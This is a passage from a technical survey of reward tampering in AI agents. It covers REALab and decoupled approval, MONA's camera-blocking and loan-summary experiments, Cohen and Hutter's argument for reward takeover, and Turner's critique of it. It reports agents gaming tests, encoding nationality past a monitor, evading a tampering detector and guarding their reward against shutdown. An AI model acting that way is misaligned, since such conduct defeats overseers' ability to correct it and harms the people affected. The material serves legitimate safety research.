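when it acts at time $k$. This is current-reward-function optimisation, the principle that kept the realistic chess agent from rewriting its utility function. Everitt and colleagues credit it to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who needed it for his Gödel machines, programs that can change any part of their own code. By the initial function, the ordinary agent's plan is worth only 88 + 78 − 58 = 108, because the diamond still counts as −1. Bringing in the rocks and leaving the diamond alone is worth 166, so the agent no longer gains by switching the parameter.

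Everitt and colleagues distinguish two variants. One is the realistic agent from the chess example, which plans for later changes to its reward function. It predicts that if it passes the user, it will then fetch the diamond, which its current reward function scores at −90. It therefore walks around the user and gathers rocks.

The other variant plans as if it would follow its present reward function to the end. The direct route past the user then delivers the rocks two steps earlier and is worth 90 + 80 = 170, compared with 166 for the detour. The agent takes the direct route, the user corrects the function, and the agent fetches the diamond.

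| Agent | What it does | Observed return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | avoids the user, brings in the rocks, switches the diamond parameter, brings in the diamond | 224 | −108 |
| Current function, plans for changes | avoids the user, brings in the rocks | 166 | −166 |
| Current function, ignores changes | passes the user, brings in the diamond | 90 | 90 |

The agent that plans for changes never changes a parameter, but it gets the lowest true return of the three because it protects a reward function that was wrong from the start. It also tampers, by Everitt and colleagues' definition, because it avoids the user.

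The agent that ignores changes accepts correction but does not seek it. If the user stood two steps off the direct route, this agent would walk straight to the rocks and gather them for the whole episode. It would do nothing to protect a correct reward function from an accident. Everitt and colleagues therefore say the choice of agent depends on whether protection from accidents matters more than letting the user change the function.

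Ordinary learning methods may already favour one variant. Everitt and colleagues suggest that Q-learning may ignore changes because it values an action by the best action that could follow. SARSA, a related method, uses the action the agent actually takes next, and some versions of it may plan for changes.

Both variants also require the reward function to be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others can read the function, the agent may want to change it to convince them that it will cooperate. The function must also score the state of the world without referring to later versions of itself. For the agent that plans for changes, the function must also reveal nothing about how the world works. Otherwise the agent might alter it to see how the user reacts.

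### Learning a reward function without steering it

An agent that ignores changes to its reward function can't prepare for them. Designers can instead let the agent plan for what it will learn but prevent it from steering that learning.

*Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (Armstrong, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives two properties that a reward-learning process should have. The first is unriggability, which restricts how the process updates. If a process is riggable, the agent may knowingly accept less reward under every possible reward function to push the learning in the direction it prefers.

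Suppose the robot takes its task from the first person it asks. It knows that the manager next door will tell it to clean windows and that the caretaker at the far end of the building will tell it to mop floors. If it asks the manager, it can clean 4 windows that day and score 4. If it walks to the caretaker, it can mop 10 rooms and score 10, so it makes the walk. Without the walk, it would have had time to mop another room and clean a window. It could therefore have asked the manager, mopped 11 rooms and cleaned one window, which is more of both tasks than it did, but that plan would have scored only 1 because the robot would have counted only windows.

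An agent can sometimes manipulate even an unriggable process, for instance by inverting it. Suppose the caretaker asks for windows on half of all days and floors on the other half, and the ladder is missing only on window days. A robot that swaps the two messages will need the ladder only on days when it is there. Both tasks are still equally likely, so the swap favours neither on average, but the robot now does the wrong task every day.

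The second property, uninfluenceability, also rules out the swap, because what the agent learns must depend on something its actions cannot change. But this property requires the designer to decide a great deal in advance. As Armstrong and colleagues put it, if the agent learns by asking a parent, somebody has to define "asking" and "parent".

Direct learning is one of two ways Everitt and colleagues describe to build an uninfluenceable learner. The utility nodes depend on the intended function $\Theta^R_*$, which the agent never sees, and the user's instructions are evidence about it. No arrow leads from the agent's actions to $\Theta^R_*$. The instructions affect the reward only through the agent's later actions, so the agent can gain from influencing the instructions only by making them more informative.

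In the rocks-and-diamonds example, this gives the agent a reason to seek out the user. Suppose the user stands two steps off the direct route, and the agent thinks the designer is equally likely to want rocks or diamonds. Anything the agent collects without asking has an expected value of 0, because one reward function is the negative of the other. After asking, it can earn 88 + 78 = 166 from the rocks or 88 from the diamond, an average of 127, so it makes the detour.

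As with Dewey's value learner, however, the designer must specify how instructions relate to the intended function. The agent can't learn this relationship from data, since it never observes the true reward. If the designer specifies it incorrectly, the agent may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative. An agent that wants more information may also get it by unwelcome means, such as forcefully interrogating the user.

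In the other construction, the agent maximises a counterfactual reward function, which is the one it predicts the user would have given it if it had followed a fixed, safe policy. In the grid, the safe policy might be to walk to the user and stay there. The agent predicts that the user would then have corrected the parameters, so it gathers diamonds even if it has never met the user in this episode. Designers don't have to specify how instructions relate to the intended function, but the agent has to learn enough about cause and effect to predict what would have happened. It may also ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy.

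Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the approaches by having the agent ignore possible changes to the learning process. It would still plan for what it might learn, and if the learning went wrong, the user could replace the process without the agent resisting.

### Protecting the inputs

None of these designs stops an agent from feeding false observations to an unchanged reward function. In a second version of the grid, the agent sees only four nearby tiles, and the reward function counts the diamonds in the agent's latest view of the goal area. The agent can step on a special tile to stick a small picture of a diamond to its camera lens, and the picture moves with it. The agent gets the highest observed reward by covering its whole view with fake diamonds and then going to the goal area.

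If the reward function takes the full history of actions and observations as input, the reward can depend on how the agent got there. For example, the function could reward only an agent that takes one step up, then moves right and stops, which is the best way to bring in the real diamond. Everitt and colleagues point out that such a function always exists if some fixed policy reliably does the task. But a designer who already knows that policy could program it directly. A useful function would have to identify success reached in ways the designer had not thought of, even when the agent can alter the evidence.

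The alternative is to compute reward from the agent's beliefs about the world, as in Hibbard's model-based utility functions. The reward function then has to interpret the agent's model correctly. Suppose the agent is 90% confident that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2, and stores this as (0.9, 0.1). If later training changes the order of the two entries, the same belief becomes (0.1, 0.9), and an unchanged reward function will encourage the opposite behaviour. An agent that plans for such changes has a reason to keep its model from changing, even if the change would improve it. An agent that ignores them has no incentive to influence its future model if the model is private and the reward function is fixed. In either case, beliefs can represent progress on the task only if observations sometimes reveal that progress.

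### An objective that training may not produce

The diagrams assume an agent that maximises the sum of its utility nodes. Model-free methods, which learn what to do without building a model of the world, may not produce such an agent. For example, if an agent trained by policy gradient never stepped on a parameter tile during training, no reward strengthened that action, even if the diagram implies that the action is valuable. A policy may also have learned to tamper for a reason the diagram doesn't show.

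Everitt and colleagues say their claims cover only outer alignment, which is whether the training process has the right objective. Whether the trained model pursues that objective is a separate problem, called inner alignment.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, raise a similar objection to earlier work that takes the agent's utility function as known. They ask how one can tell from a learning algorithm's code alone which function it optimises, if any. They instead examine which behaviour the algorithm's updates make more likely at each step and which policy it eventually settles on. Their test requires a world in which a learning agent can reach its own reward channel.

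### Rewards made of blocks

Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) built such a world, *REALab*, at DeepMind. In most simulated environments, the reward reaches the agent through a channel outside the simulated world, where no action can affect it. REALab removes this channel and stores the reward in simulated physical objects called registers. A typical register is a pair of blocks, and the distance between them along one axis encodes the reward.

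The agent can push, carry or throw these blocks like anything else in the room. Moving the offset block corrupts only the next reading, because the system puts that block back in place when it writes a new value. Moving the base block corrupts every later reading. Kumar and colleagues don't distinguish between tampering with a reward function and overwriting its output, since the agent receives the same numbers either way.

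The formal model behind REALab extends the corrupt reward process by letting the agent ask questions. At each step, the agent takes an action and submits a query, such as "how good would this action be?" The supervisor gives true feedback, but the state of the world may corrupt it before it reaches the agent.

In the main task, Unlock Door, the agent collects small apples worth 1 each in a large room. A large apple worth 10 lies behind a door that opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small ones first. An ordinary agent ignored the apples, went straight to the registers and carried the blocks away, because moving them changed its observed reward far more than any apple did.

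### Decoupled approval

Uesato and colleagues used REALab to compare several learning methods. Their proposal, decoupled approval, differs from ordinary reinforcement learning in two ways. First, it replaces reward with approval, a supervisor's judgement of how good an action is, given its long-term consequences. The agent can then choose the action with the highest approval at each step without adding up later rewards, so it has no incentive to travel to a register to tamper with it later.

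An agent that is already beside a register can still tamper with the feedback on its current action. The second idea addresses this by drawing two actions independently from the same policy. The agent carries out one of them, $a$, and asks about the other, $k$. Training then adjusts the probability of the action it asked about:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, \tilde d\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)$$

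where $\tilde d$ is the approval that the agent observes, possibly corrupted.

Suppose the agent is equally likely to pick an apple or push a block. The supervisor's approval is 1 for picking and 0 for pushing, but pushing the block adds 10 to the number the agent receives. If the agent always asks about the action it takes, it sees 1 after picking and 10 after pushing, so training favours pushing. If it instead chooses which action to ask about independently of the action it takes, it pushes the block half the time whichever action it asks about. This raises both answers by 5 on average, to 6 for picking and 5 for pushing. Picking keeps its advantage of 1, so training favours it.

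The proof generalises this example and assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the feedback whatever the agent asks about. Because the agent draws $a$ and $k$ independently, the added amount then cancels out of the expected update. Uesato and colleagues concede that this assumption is too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call self-aggrandising actions, which raise the feedback specifically for queries about those same actions. An example would be a robot convincing the caretaker that being convinced is valuable.

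In the experiment, the approval came from a neural network that Uesato and colleagues had trained with a secure reward channel. They counted an episode as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10. The table gives the results for Unlock Door, averaged over 5,000 episodes and, for most agents, two training runs.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
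|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure reward channel during training | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with the secure channel had nothing to gain from the blocks but still disturbed them in 6% of episodes, and the policy-gradient agent with decoupled approval tampered no more often. Most of the improvement over ordinary learning came from approval without decoupling, which cut tampering from 78% to 18% or 26%. Agents trained this way gathered apples until their route brought them to a register, then threw or carried it. Decoupling matters most when the task takes the agent close to its reward channel.

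Uesato and colleagues tested the detector on held-out episodes in which an ordinary agent tampered, and it caught every one. But an agent trained against the detector learned to move each block a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without triggering the detector.

The results also support the objection about known utility functions. The Q-learning version of decoupled approval corrects for the agent asking about some actions more often than others. Without this correction, the agent received the same kind of approval but tampered in 19% of episodes instead of 12%. The feedback function alone therefore did not determine what the agent learned to do.

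This early demonstration with neural-network agents used a supervisor that was close to ideal. A human supervisor would have to judge actions that the agent never takes, which Uesato and colleagues expect to be harder than judging the actions it does take. Training took about 100 million steps, far more than people could assess.

### Blocking the camera

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed the approval idea for tampering that takes several steps. The title stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Their agent chooses the action that maximises

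$$r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. In the causal influence diagram for this agent, no path leads from its present action through later states or rewards to a utility node. It therefore has no incentive to prepare a trick that pays off later. An ordinary agent, which adds up all later rewards, has an incentive to control every later state.

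Their test for sensor tampering, Camera Dropbox, adapts a toy model that Armstrong published in 2015. In most of the experiments, an agent moves around a 4 × 4 grid with two boxes and a hole in the bottom left corner. It receives a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 at each step. A camera pointed along the bottom row ends the episode when it detects a box entering the hole. The designer wants only one box in the hole, so the true reward is 1 for the first box and −1 for any other. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push both boxes into the hole.

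Suppose the intended solution takes 8 steps and the trick takes 20. The observed return is then 0.92 for the intended solution and 1.80 for the trick, but the trick's true return is −0.20. An agent that looks far enough ahead will block the camera. An agent that considers only one step doesn't count the second box when deciding whether to block the camera, so it relies on the approval for guidance.

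Farquhar and colleagues calculated this approval from a policy that already solved the task as intended and added random noise to imitate a less reliable overseer. They then varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised, from 1 to the full 50.

With accurate approval, the one-step agent pushed in a single box, and agents with longer horizons blocked the camera more often. With noisy approval, agents needed a longer horizon to solve the task consistently, but even with a lot of noise, agents with some intermediate horizons performed well without blocking the camera. With no approval, agents also needed a longer horizon to solve the task, though they blocked the camera less than agents with very noisy approval.

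Neural-network agents behaved in the same way. Over ten runs each, MONA training led to the intended behaviour, while ordinary training led to blocking the camera. MONA also corrected an agent that began training with a policy of always blocking the camera, so exploration alone does not explain the difference. In another variant, the agent needed one, two or three boxes to block the view. When the trick required more boxes, agents learned it only at longer horizons. In practice, a designer would not know how many steps the shortest trick takes.

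Farquhar and colleagues also tested MONA on language models based on Gemini 1.5 Flash. In one task, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote code and was rewarded when the code passed those tests. After about 500 steps of ordinary training, the model typically repeated one trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested only an already sorted list and wrote code that returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA had a lower observed reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

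In a second task, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it based only on the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. Farquhar and colleagues constructed the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. A right answer scored 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The ordinarily trained model exceeded this by writing more negative summaries for applicants of one nationality, without triggering the monitor. The MONA model scored close to 0.4, and its decisions did not depend on nationality.

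The protection depends on where the approval comes from. In a variant of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model make the decision from each summary, and used the result as approval. The trained model again encoded nationality in the tone of its summaries, because this steered the fixed copy towards decisions that scored well. The overseer therefore has to base approval on whether they think an action will help, without using what happens afterwards.

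This restriction prevents the agent from learning good strategies that the overseer fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues cite move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose reward hacking they thought developers could still detect and correct. MONA also leaves the agent with an incentive to control the approval of its present action, for example by making a human rater believe the action will turn out well.

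## Does reward mean the message or what the message reports?

A causal diagram shows what the designer knows about the reward channel, but an agent that has to learn how the world works starts without the diagram and must infer from experience what its reward depends on. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argued that such an agent can never tell a message from what the message refers to. Suppose people send the agent a large reward because something in the world pleases them. The agent may conclude that sending the reward was what pleased them, and no observation can refute this.

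### A box, a camera and two hypotheses

In Cohen and Hutter's example in The Conversation, a magic box reports how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the box, and the agent receives the number in the picture as its reward. The example sets aside the difficulty of judging how well the world is going. In *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, Cohen said he had seen no convincing way to turn the instruction "make the world better" into a program that selects actions as intended. Designers therefore need some physical process that turns the state of the world into a signal.

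After some experience, the agent can explain its rewards in at least two ways. The distal hypothesis is that reward equals the number the box displays, and the proximal hypothesis is that it equals the number the camera captures. The names refer to how far the supposed source of reward is from the agent's computation. Cohen took them from the "problem of distal content", the philosophical puzzle of how a thought can be about a distant object rather than the nearer events that cause it. Other proximal hypotheses place the source even closer to the agent, for example in the wire that carries the number to it.

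As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, both hypotheses predict every reward correctly, so more data of the same kind doesn't help the agent distinguish them. An agent that starts by assigning probability 0.1 to the proximal hypothesis and 0.9 to the distal one will assign the same probabilities after 10,000 ordinary steps.

The agent can test the hypotheses by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera while the box displays 0.6. The distal hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.6, but the agent receives 1. Any test of this kind must give the same result, because the reward depends on the camera's input, and the box can affect the reward only through that input.

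An interviewer suggested that the designers could hold up the paper themselves during training and tell the agent that these rewards don't count. Cohen replied that they would need a signal, such as a button, and the agent could then adopt the hypothesis that reward equals what the camera sees unless somebody presses the button. This hypothesis is slightly more complicated than the original proximal one but fits all the data. He thought that enough such complications might lead an agent to ignore proximal hypotheses altogether, and wanted researchers to find out whether that is feasible.

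Everitt and Hutter's value reinforcement learner likewise relied on assigning a low prior probability to the hypothesis that the principal values the observed number itself. Cohen and colleagues' argument suggests that this probability would have to be very low, because the agent can lose so little by testing the hypothesis.

### What a test is worth

Some illustrative figures show how cheap. Suppose the agent's belief in the proximal hypothesis is 0.1, its ordinary reward is 0.6 per step, and it has 1,000 steps left. If the proximal hypothesis is true, the agent can keep a 1 in front of the camera and gain an extra 0.4 per step, or about 400 in total. The expected gain from finding out is therefore about

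$$0.1 \times (1 - 0.6) \times 1{,}000 = 40$$

A one-step test loses the agent at most 1, the largest reward possible in one step. With these figures, the test is worthwhile for any belief above 0.25%. For an agent that expects 0.6 per step, Ring and Orseau's worst-case threshold for using the delusion box would be about 71%. Their threshold is much higher because they compare using the box at every step with ignoring it at every step, while an agent that can test first risks only one step's reward.

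The agent stands to lose more by testing if people may switch it off for trying. Suppose that happens with probability $s$ and ends all further reward. If we ignore any reward lost during the test step itself, the agent expects $(1-s)(600 + 40)$ if it tests and 600 if it doesn't, so testing raises its expected reward only if $s$ is below about 6%. Cohen answers that a brilliant agent can usually think of an experiment that sacrifices little reward. Here the experiment would also have to be one that nobody notices or minds.

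### Six assumptions

In the interview, Cohen listed six assumptions behind the argument. The first four lead an agent to test its reward channel and then take it over:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about what it should maximise at least as well as a person would. An agent that has to play a series of unfamiliar video games, for instance, must guess what scores points in each and check its guesses. The assumption may fail for an agent with one narrow task, which can do well without working out what the task is.
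2. The agent plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information. Cohen expected normal progress in reinforcement learning to produce such agents, but he had himself designed a pessimistic agent that is an exception.
3. The agent doesn't find the distal hypothesis far more plausible than the proximal one from the start. A chess program probably would. "I get reward when I win" is much simpler than a hypothesis about a computer on planet Earth that evaluates the game, and the program could hardly test the difference by moving pawns. But an agent whose work already requires a detailed model of cameras and computers can represent the proximal hypothesis at little extra cost.
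4. Testing costs little compared with what the agent could gain. This fails if the agent cares about only its next few rewards, or if any test is likely to get it switched off.

The other two assumptions turn tampering into a conflict with people:

5. If the agent has a rich enough choice of actions, it can probably gain enough power to secure its reward against all interference, and a sufficiently advanced agent would find out how. Designers could make this false by limiting what the agent's actions can affect.
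6. A sufficiently advanced agent would beat a less capable opponent in any contest that it is possible to win. This may not help an agent that is only slightly more capable than the people and machines opposing it.

Once a photograph covers the camera, the agent would still plan to stop anyone from removing the photograph. University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, a news article about the paper, compares the agent to a heroin addict, except that the stimulus doesn't impair its thinking. Ring and Orseau's reward agent also turned to protecting its own code once it had falsified its reward.

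The agent can also never be completely certain that its reward is safe. Cohen and Hutter mention threats from asteroids, cosmic rays and meddling humans, and observe that more energy can always reduce the risk. Suppose the agent expects a reward of 1 every second for a million years, and could reduce the chance of losing all of it from one in a million to one in ten million. That would raise its expected total reward by about 28 million, so the agent would give up millions of rewards to achieve it. People need energy too, for example to grow food, so Cohen and Hutter expect people to compete with the agent for energy and lose.

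This step requires an agent that is powerful, cares about the very distant future, and has no other reason to save energy. Cohen remarked that people intuitively feel that spending energy is bad, but that it is unclear how to build this intuition into an agent.

The agent's behavior also depends on which hypothesis it holds. An agent convinced of the distal hypothesis would try to raise the number on the magic box, which by assumption means making the world better. It might still seek power to do so. If the reward instead came from a person reporting their satisfaction, such an agent would have a reason not to take over, because the person might dislike it.

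The interviewers asked whether people could use other advanced agents for defence. Cohen thought this wouldn't work if the defenders would also tamper with their own rewards given the chance, because a more capable agent could offer to secure the highest reward for all of them and they would have no reason to refuse. One interviewer pointed out that large and capable groups of people had tried to take over the world and failed. Cohen agreed that it is hard. The sixth assumption does not specify how capable an agent would have to be.

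He also doubted that a somewhat less advanced agent would cause a smaller disaster of the same kind. If the agent can't defeat people, they will switch it off when it does anything that looks bad, so tampering is a poor way for it to get reward. This makes the argument hard to test, because good behaviour by an agent that people can switch off is compatible with Cohen's prediction about an agent too advanced for them to stop.

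### Proposed ways out

Cohen and colleagues treat the assumptions as a guide to safer designs, because an agent that doesn't satisfy all of them may not behave this way.

A myopic agent looks only a few rewards ahead. In the example above, the expected gain from a test falls from 40 to 0.4 if the agent has ten steps left. Cohen found it hard to imagine an agent taking over the world to improve its rewards over the next hour. But he warned that an agent might break the clock that ends its hour, so designers should ask how long that would take. In Farquhar and colleagues' Camera Dropbox experiment, agents with longer horizons blocked the camera more often, which fits the idea that shorter horizons weaken the incentive to tamper. The experiment doesn't separate the two hypotheses, however, because the camera doesn't deliver the reward.

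Cohen has also proposed combining a limited horizon with isolation. An operator enters a sealed room with the agent, reads its text and gives it rewards, and the agent maximizes only the rewards it receives before the door opens. It might manipulate the operator, but nothing the operator did afterwards would increase its reward. The agent could still learn from all its earlier sessions, but everyone else would benefit only from what the operator had understood.

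Cohen preferred imitation learning, in which a system predicts what a person would do and does that. No person has ever taken over the world, so doing so would be an obvious mistake for a good imitator. He acknowledged that other safety researchers disagree. Imitation offers no direct way to do better than people, and the protection can fail once designers add a reward. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), which Cohen co-wrote, studies a method that lets a policy seek reward but penalises it for departing from an imitator. If the imitator gives an action probability $p$, the penalty for always taking that action is $\ln(1/p)$. A cautious Bayesian imitator might give one chance in a million to something a person would never do, because it can't rule it out. The penalty is then only about 14, and a large enough reward outweighs it. Quantilisation has a similar weakness when it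 relies on an uncertain imitator. The paper's remedy is an imitator that gives probability only to actions it is confident a person might take, and asks for help when those probabilities add up to too little.

Cohen's pessimistic agent is risk-averse. It considers several plausible models of the world and judges each action by the lowest reward that any of them predicts. Suppose three models predict rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0 for covering the camera, and 0.6, 0.6 and 0.55 for ordinary work. Covering the camera has the higher average, but the pessimistic agent compares 0 with 0.55 and keeps working. When every option looks bad, it asks a human mentor to act, and it eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. How far it could surpass the mentor depends on how pessimistic it is. Cohen was still struggling to make a practical version work, but he praised RAMBO, a method by Marc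 Rigter and colleagues in which a policy network is trained to raise the expected reward while a world-model is trained to lower it without contradicting the recorded data.

Cohen argued that the ambiguity also arises in inverse reinforcement learning, where the agent infers people's goals from their actions. The people may have acted for their own good, but their actions also reliably caused a record of human behaviour to enter the agent's machine. An agent that took producing such records to be the goal would seize the machine to keep them coming. Cohen conceded that an agent might find this interpretation less plausible from the start than the corresponding interpretation of rewards.

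### Does a trained agent want reward?

All of this assumes an agent that tries to maximise reward and is unsure where that reward comes from. The interviewers asked about an objection in Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*. Turner was writing mainly about policy-gradient training, in which reward changes the network after it has acted. He argued that a network trained this way will probably not come to value the reward signal itself as its main goal.

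The cleaning robot can illustrate his argument. Suppose a caretaker presses a button whenever the robot mops up a stain, and each press strengthens whatever computations led to the mopping. Those would be computations for recognising stains and reaching for the mop, and they need not involve the button. Later the robot learns, correctly, that the button causes the updates to its network. It could now press the button itself, but training has never strengthened a tendency to act in order to get the button pressed. If the robot by now cares about clean floors, it even has a reason not to press the button, because doing so would strengthen button-pressing and the robot would end up cleaning less. Hibbard had given much the same reason for not taking methamphetamine.

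Turner disputed the common reply that training should eventually produce policies that want reward because it selects for policies that get a lot of it. Turner argued that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If a robot gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object in sight, then training selects for reaching red objects as strongly as for getting reward. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness but didn't produce people who mainly pursue it. Turner also discounted the theorems showing that some learning algorithms converge to the best policy for a reward function, because they require the agent to explore very thoroughly, and an agent that tried every action in the real world would soon destroy itself.

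Turner accepted that some agents can pursue reward. AIXI does so because it is defined to maximize expected reward, but he saw no evidence that trained systems become more like AIXI as they improve. He also thought that some people value reward for its own sake, so learning can produce such a motive.

Cohen gave Hear This Idea several replies, one of which avoids the word "reward". An agent that keeps facing unfamiliar video games has to treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence about what it should be doing. That observation arrives through a physical process, and the agent can interfere with that process. Similarly, a chatbot that had learned to aim for hearing "perfect, that's great" could tamper with its microphone.

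Cohen also asked whether an agent could get far more reward than any person without trying to. He accepted that this might happen in a narrow task such as chess. One person would say that a chess program believes reward comes from winning, and another would say that it just wants to win. Cohen thought these described the same thing, but he preferred the first description because it draws attention to the very strong bias towards the distal hypothesis that such a program needs.

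Cohen replied that evolution is a slow and crude optimiser, and that sperm banks are too recent for it to have adapted people to them. A reinforcement-learning system with a good world-model could simulate a world with sperm banks and adjust its policy in advance.

### Planners and policies

Turner and Cohen largely agree about an agent whose program predicts reward and picks the action with the highest prediction, but they disagree about how many trained policies will work that way. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question, cites the writer Gwern's argument that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. In principle, a method without an explicit world-model could still train a network that plans internally and aims for reward. Whether the network does so depends on the task and on what it has learned.

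Cohen's two descriptions of the chess program are equivalent only until the program encounters evidence against the belief. Suppose a draught blows a poster of a clean corridor in front of the camera, and the robot's score rises. A robot that wants reward and believed it came from clean floors learns that posters also produce it, and may look for more posters. A robot that wants clean floors learns only that its score can be wrong, and its plans don't change unless further training changes its network.

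This also limits what Cohen and colleagues' test can show. Holding a paper in front of the camera refutes a claim about which numbers reach the agent, but not the claim that the designers care about the number on the box. The agent will switch to the proximal goal only if it was already pursuing the number it receives, or if it treats that number as conclusive evidence of its goal.

Cohen's video-game argument remains relevant because an agent with many different tasks can't have a fixed goal such as clean floors or finished levels. It has to infer its goal from some signal while acting, and may never have encountered a case in which the signal didn't match the task. It might treat the score as the goal or as a fallible report about the goal. Both interpretations are compatible with high performance, so the outcome depends on which one training inclines the network to assume, the subject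 of Cohen's third assumption.

In *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner withdrew one of his earlier arguments, that an agent early in training knows nothing about reward and so cannot be thinking about it. Language models read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen thoughts of reward they already have. They may also have learned that clever AI systems are supposed to always seek reward, and act accordingly. Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that standard training will not produce it spontaneously.

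He said that to prove him wrong, a system would have to choose a higher reward signal over task completion more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks. It would have to do so after standard training, without instructions to maximise reward or demonstrations of doing so. It would also have to interfere with the signal itself, so finding an unintended way to pass a test wouldn't count. One commenter doubted that this last distinction was natural. Another replied that it might help to draw the causal chain behind the reward, then ask where the system intervenes on it or which point its plans target. On that approach, rewriting a test and overwriting the stored score break the chain at different distances from the agent.

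## Two AIXI agents that can read each other's rewards

Cohen and colleagues' agent can easily test its reward channel by holding a piece of paper in front of a camera, but an agent that dropped an anvil on itself to learn the effect on its reward could run that test only once, because the anvil would destroy it. Bensinger (2014), in *The Problem with AIXI*, argued that AIXI might run it anyway. AIXI's formula assumes that the same calculation will choose every future action, whatever happens to the machine it runs on. If AIXI noticed dirt on its camera lens, for example, it might expect to see better after smashing the camera.

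Bensinger's essay is a dialogue with Xia, an invented defender of AIXI, who suggests that people could train the machine by lowering its reward a little each time it approached a cliff. Bensinger answers that the machine would learn what its trainers consider dangerous, which may differ from what is dangerous. It might still assign some probability to a large reward at the bottom of the cliff. It would also learn that punishments come from hands near a button, and would try to find out what happens when nobody is there.

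A commenter called matheist proposed that the machine could learn from others of its kind. In the proposal, several machines running AIXItl, the version with limits on program length and computing time, share a room with cameras and mirrors, and each reads the others' observations and rewards through a jack. Matheist suggested that after some years a machine might find that the shortest programs that reproduce its own record and its neighbours' records compute all of them in the same way. If an anvil then fell on one machine and its record turned to garbage, matheist thought the others would conclude that they should avoid anvils.

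### One law for two machines

Call the surviving machine A and the crushed one B. At each step A receives

$$e_t = (o_t,\; b_t,\; r_t)$$

where $o_t$ is its camera picture, $b_t$ is what the jack shows of B's observation and reward, and $r_t$ is A's own reward. A's hypotheses have to predict $b_t$ along with everything else, so A cannot ignore B's record.

Suppose two programs fit everything A has seen, including B's destruction. The "one law" program contains a rule that an anvil landing on any of these machines permanently reduces that machine's reward to 0. The "separate laws" program applies that rule to B and gives A a separate rule. If the one-law program is $k$ bits shorter, its prior weight is $2^k$ times as great. The odds remain $2^k$ to 1 after A's observations because both programs predicted them equally well.

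Suppose that A earns 0.6 per step and has 1,000 steps left, so it can expect 600 if it avoids anvils. Under separate laws, an anvil has an even chance of raising A's reward to 1 per step and otherwise changes nothing, so A's expected total reward with an anvil is 800, compared with 0 under one law.

| Length of the one-law program | Probability of one law | Expected total if the anvil falls on A |
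|---|---|---|
| 10 bits shorter | 99.9% | 0.8 |
| the same | 50% | 400 |
| 1 bit longer | 33% | 533 |
| 2 bits longer | 20% | 640 |

A avoids the anvil in the first three cases. It does so as long as the one-law program has a probability above 25%, so that program need not be the shorter one.

Commenters on the essay disagreed about which kind of program is shorter. Bensinger expected AIXI to favour programs in which its experiences continue. Cyan objected that such a program must exempt one piece of the universe from the physics that governs everything else, which makes the program longer. itaibn0 replied that every program AIXI considers already treats that piece as special, because the program has to produce that machine's inputs. Cyan answered that treating the piece as special in this way is compatible with ordinary physics. That answer holds for the camera and the reward wire, because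 both programs must specify which machine is A, but only the separate-laws program must also exempt A from the effects of anvils.

AIXI's hypotheses take A's actions as given and predict what follows, including B's actions. One law can therefore cover what anvils do to both machines' wires, but not how both machines choose their actions. Cole Wyeth, who has discussed the problem with Hutter, reported a similar exception in a comment. He wrote that, in Hutter's view, AIXI would learn about its hardware by watching itself act, much as people see their own hand writing, except perhaps for the part that produces and stores its actions.

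### What B's record leaves out

A can read B's reward $b_t$, but it maximises only the sum of its own rewards $r_t$, which does not include $b_t$. If B's reward drops from 0.6 to 0, A loses nothing unless B was useful to it. A might deliberately drop an anvil on B, since this would answer its question without lowering its own reward. Another commenter imagined AIXI finding a computer whose outputs always matched its own. Bensinger replied that AIXI would treat the computer as a tool and experiment on it less carefully than on something it took to be itself.

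B's record can supply a forecast of A's reward, but the forecast depends on what the broken jack reads. If the crushed machine's line shows a steady 0, the one-law program predicts 0 for A. If a short circuit makes the line show a steady 1, the same program predicts a total of 1,000 over the remaining steps, and A pulls the anvil down on itself. In that case B's record is corrupt, but nothing in A's own past contradicts it.

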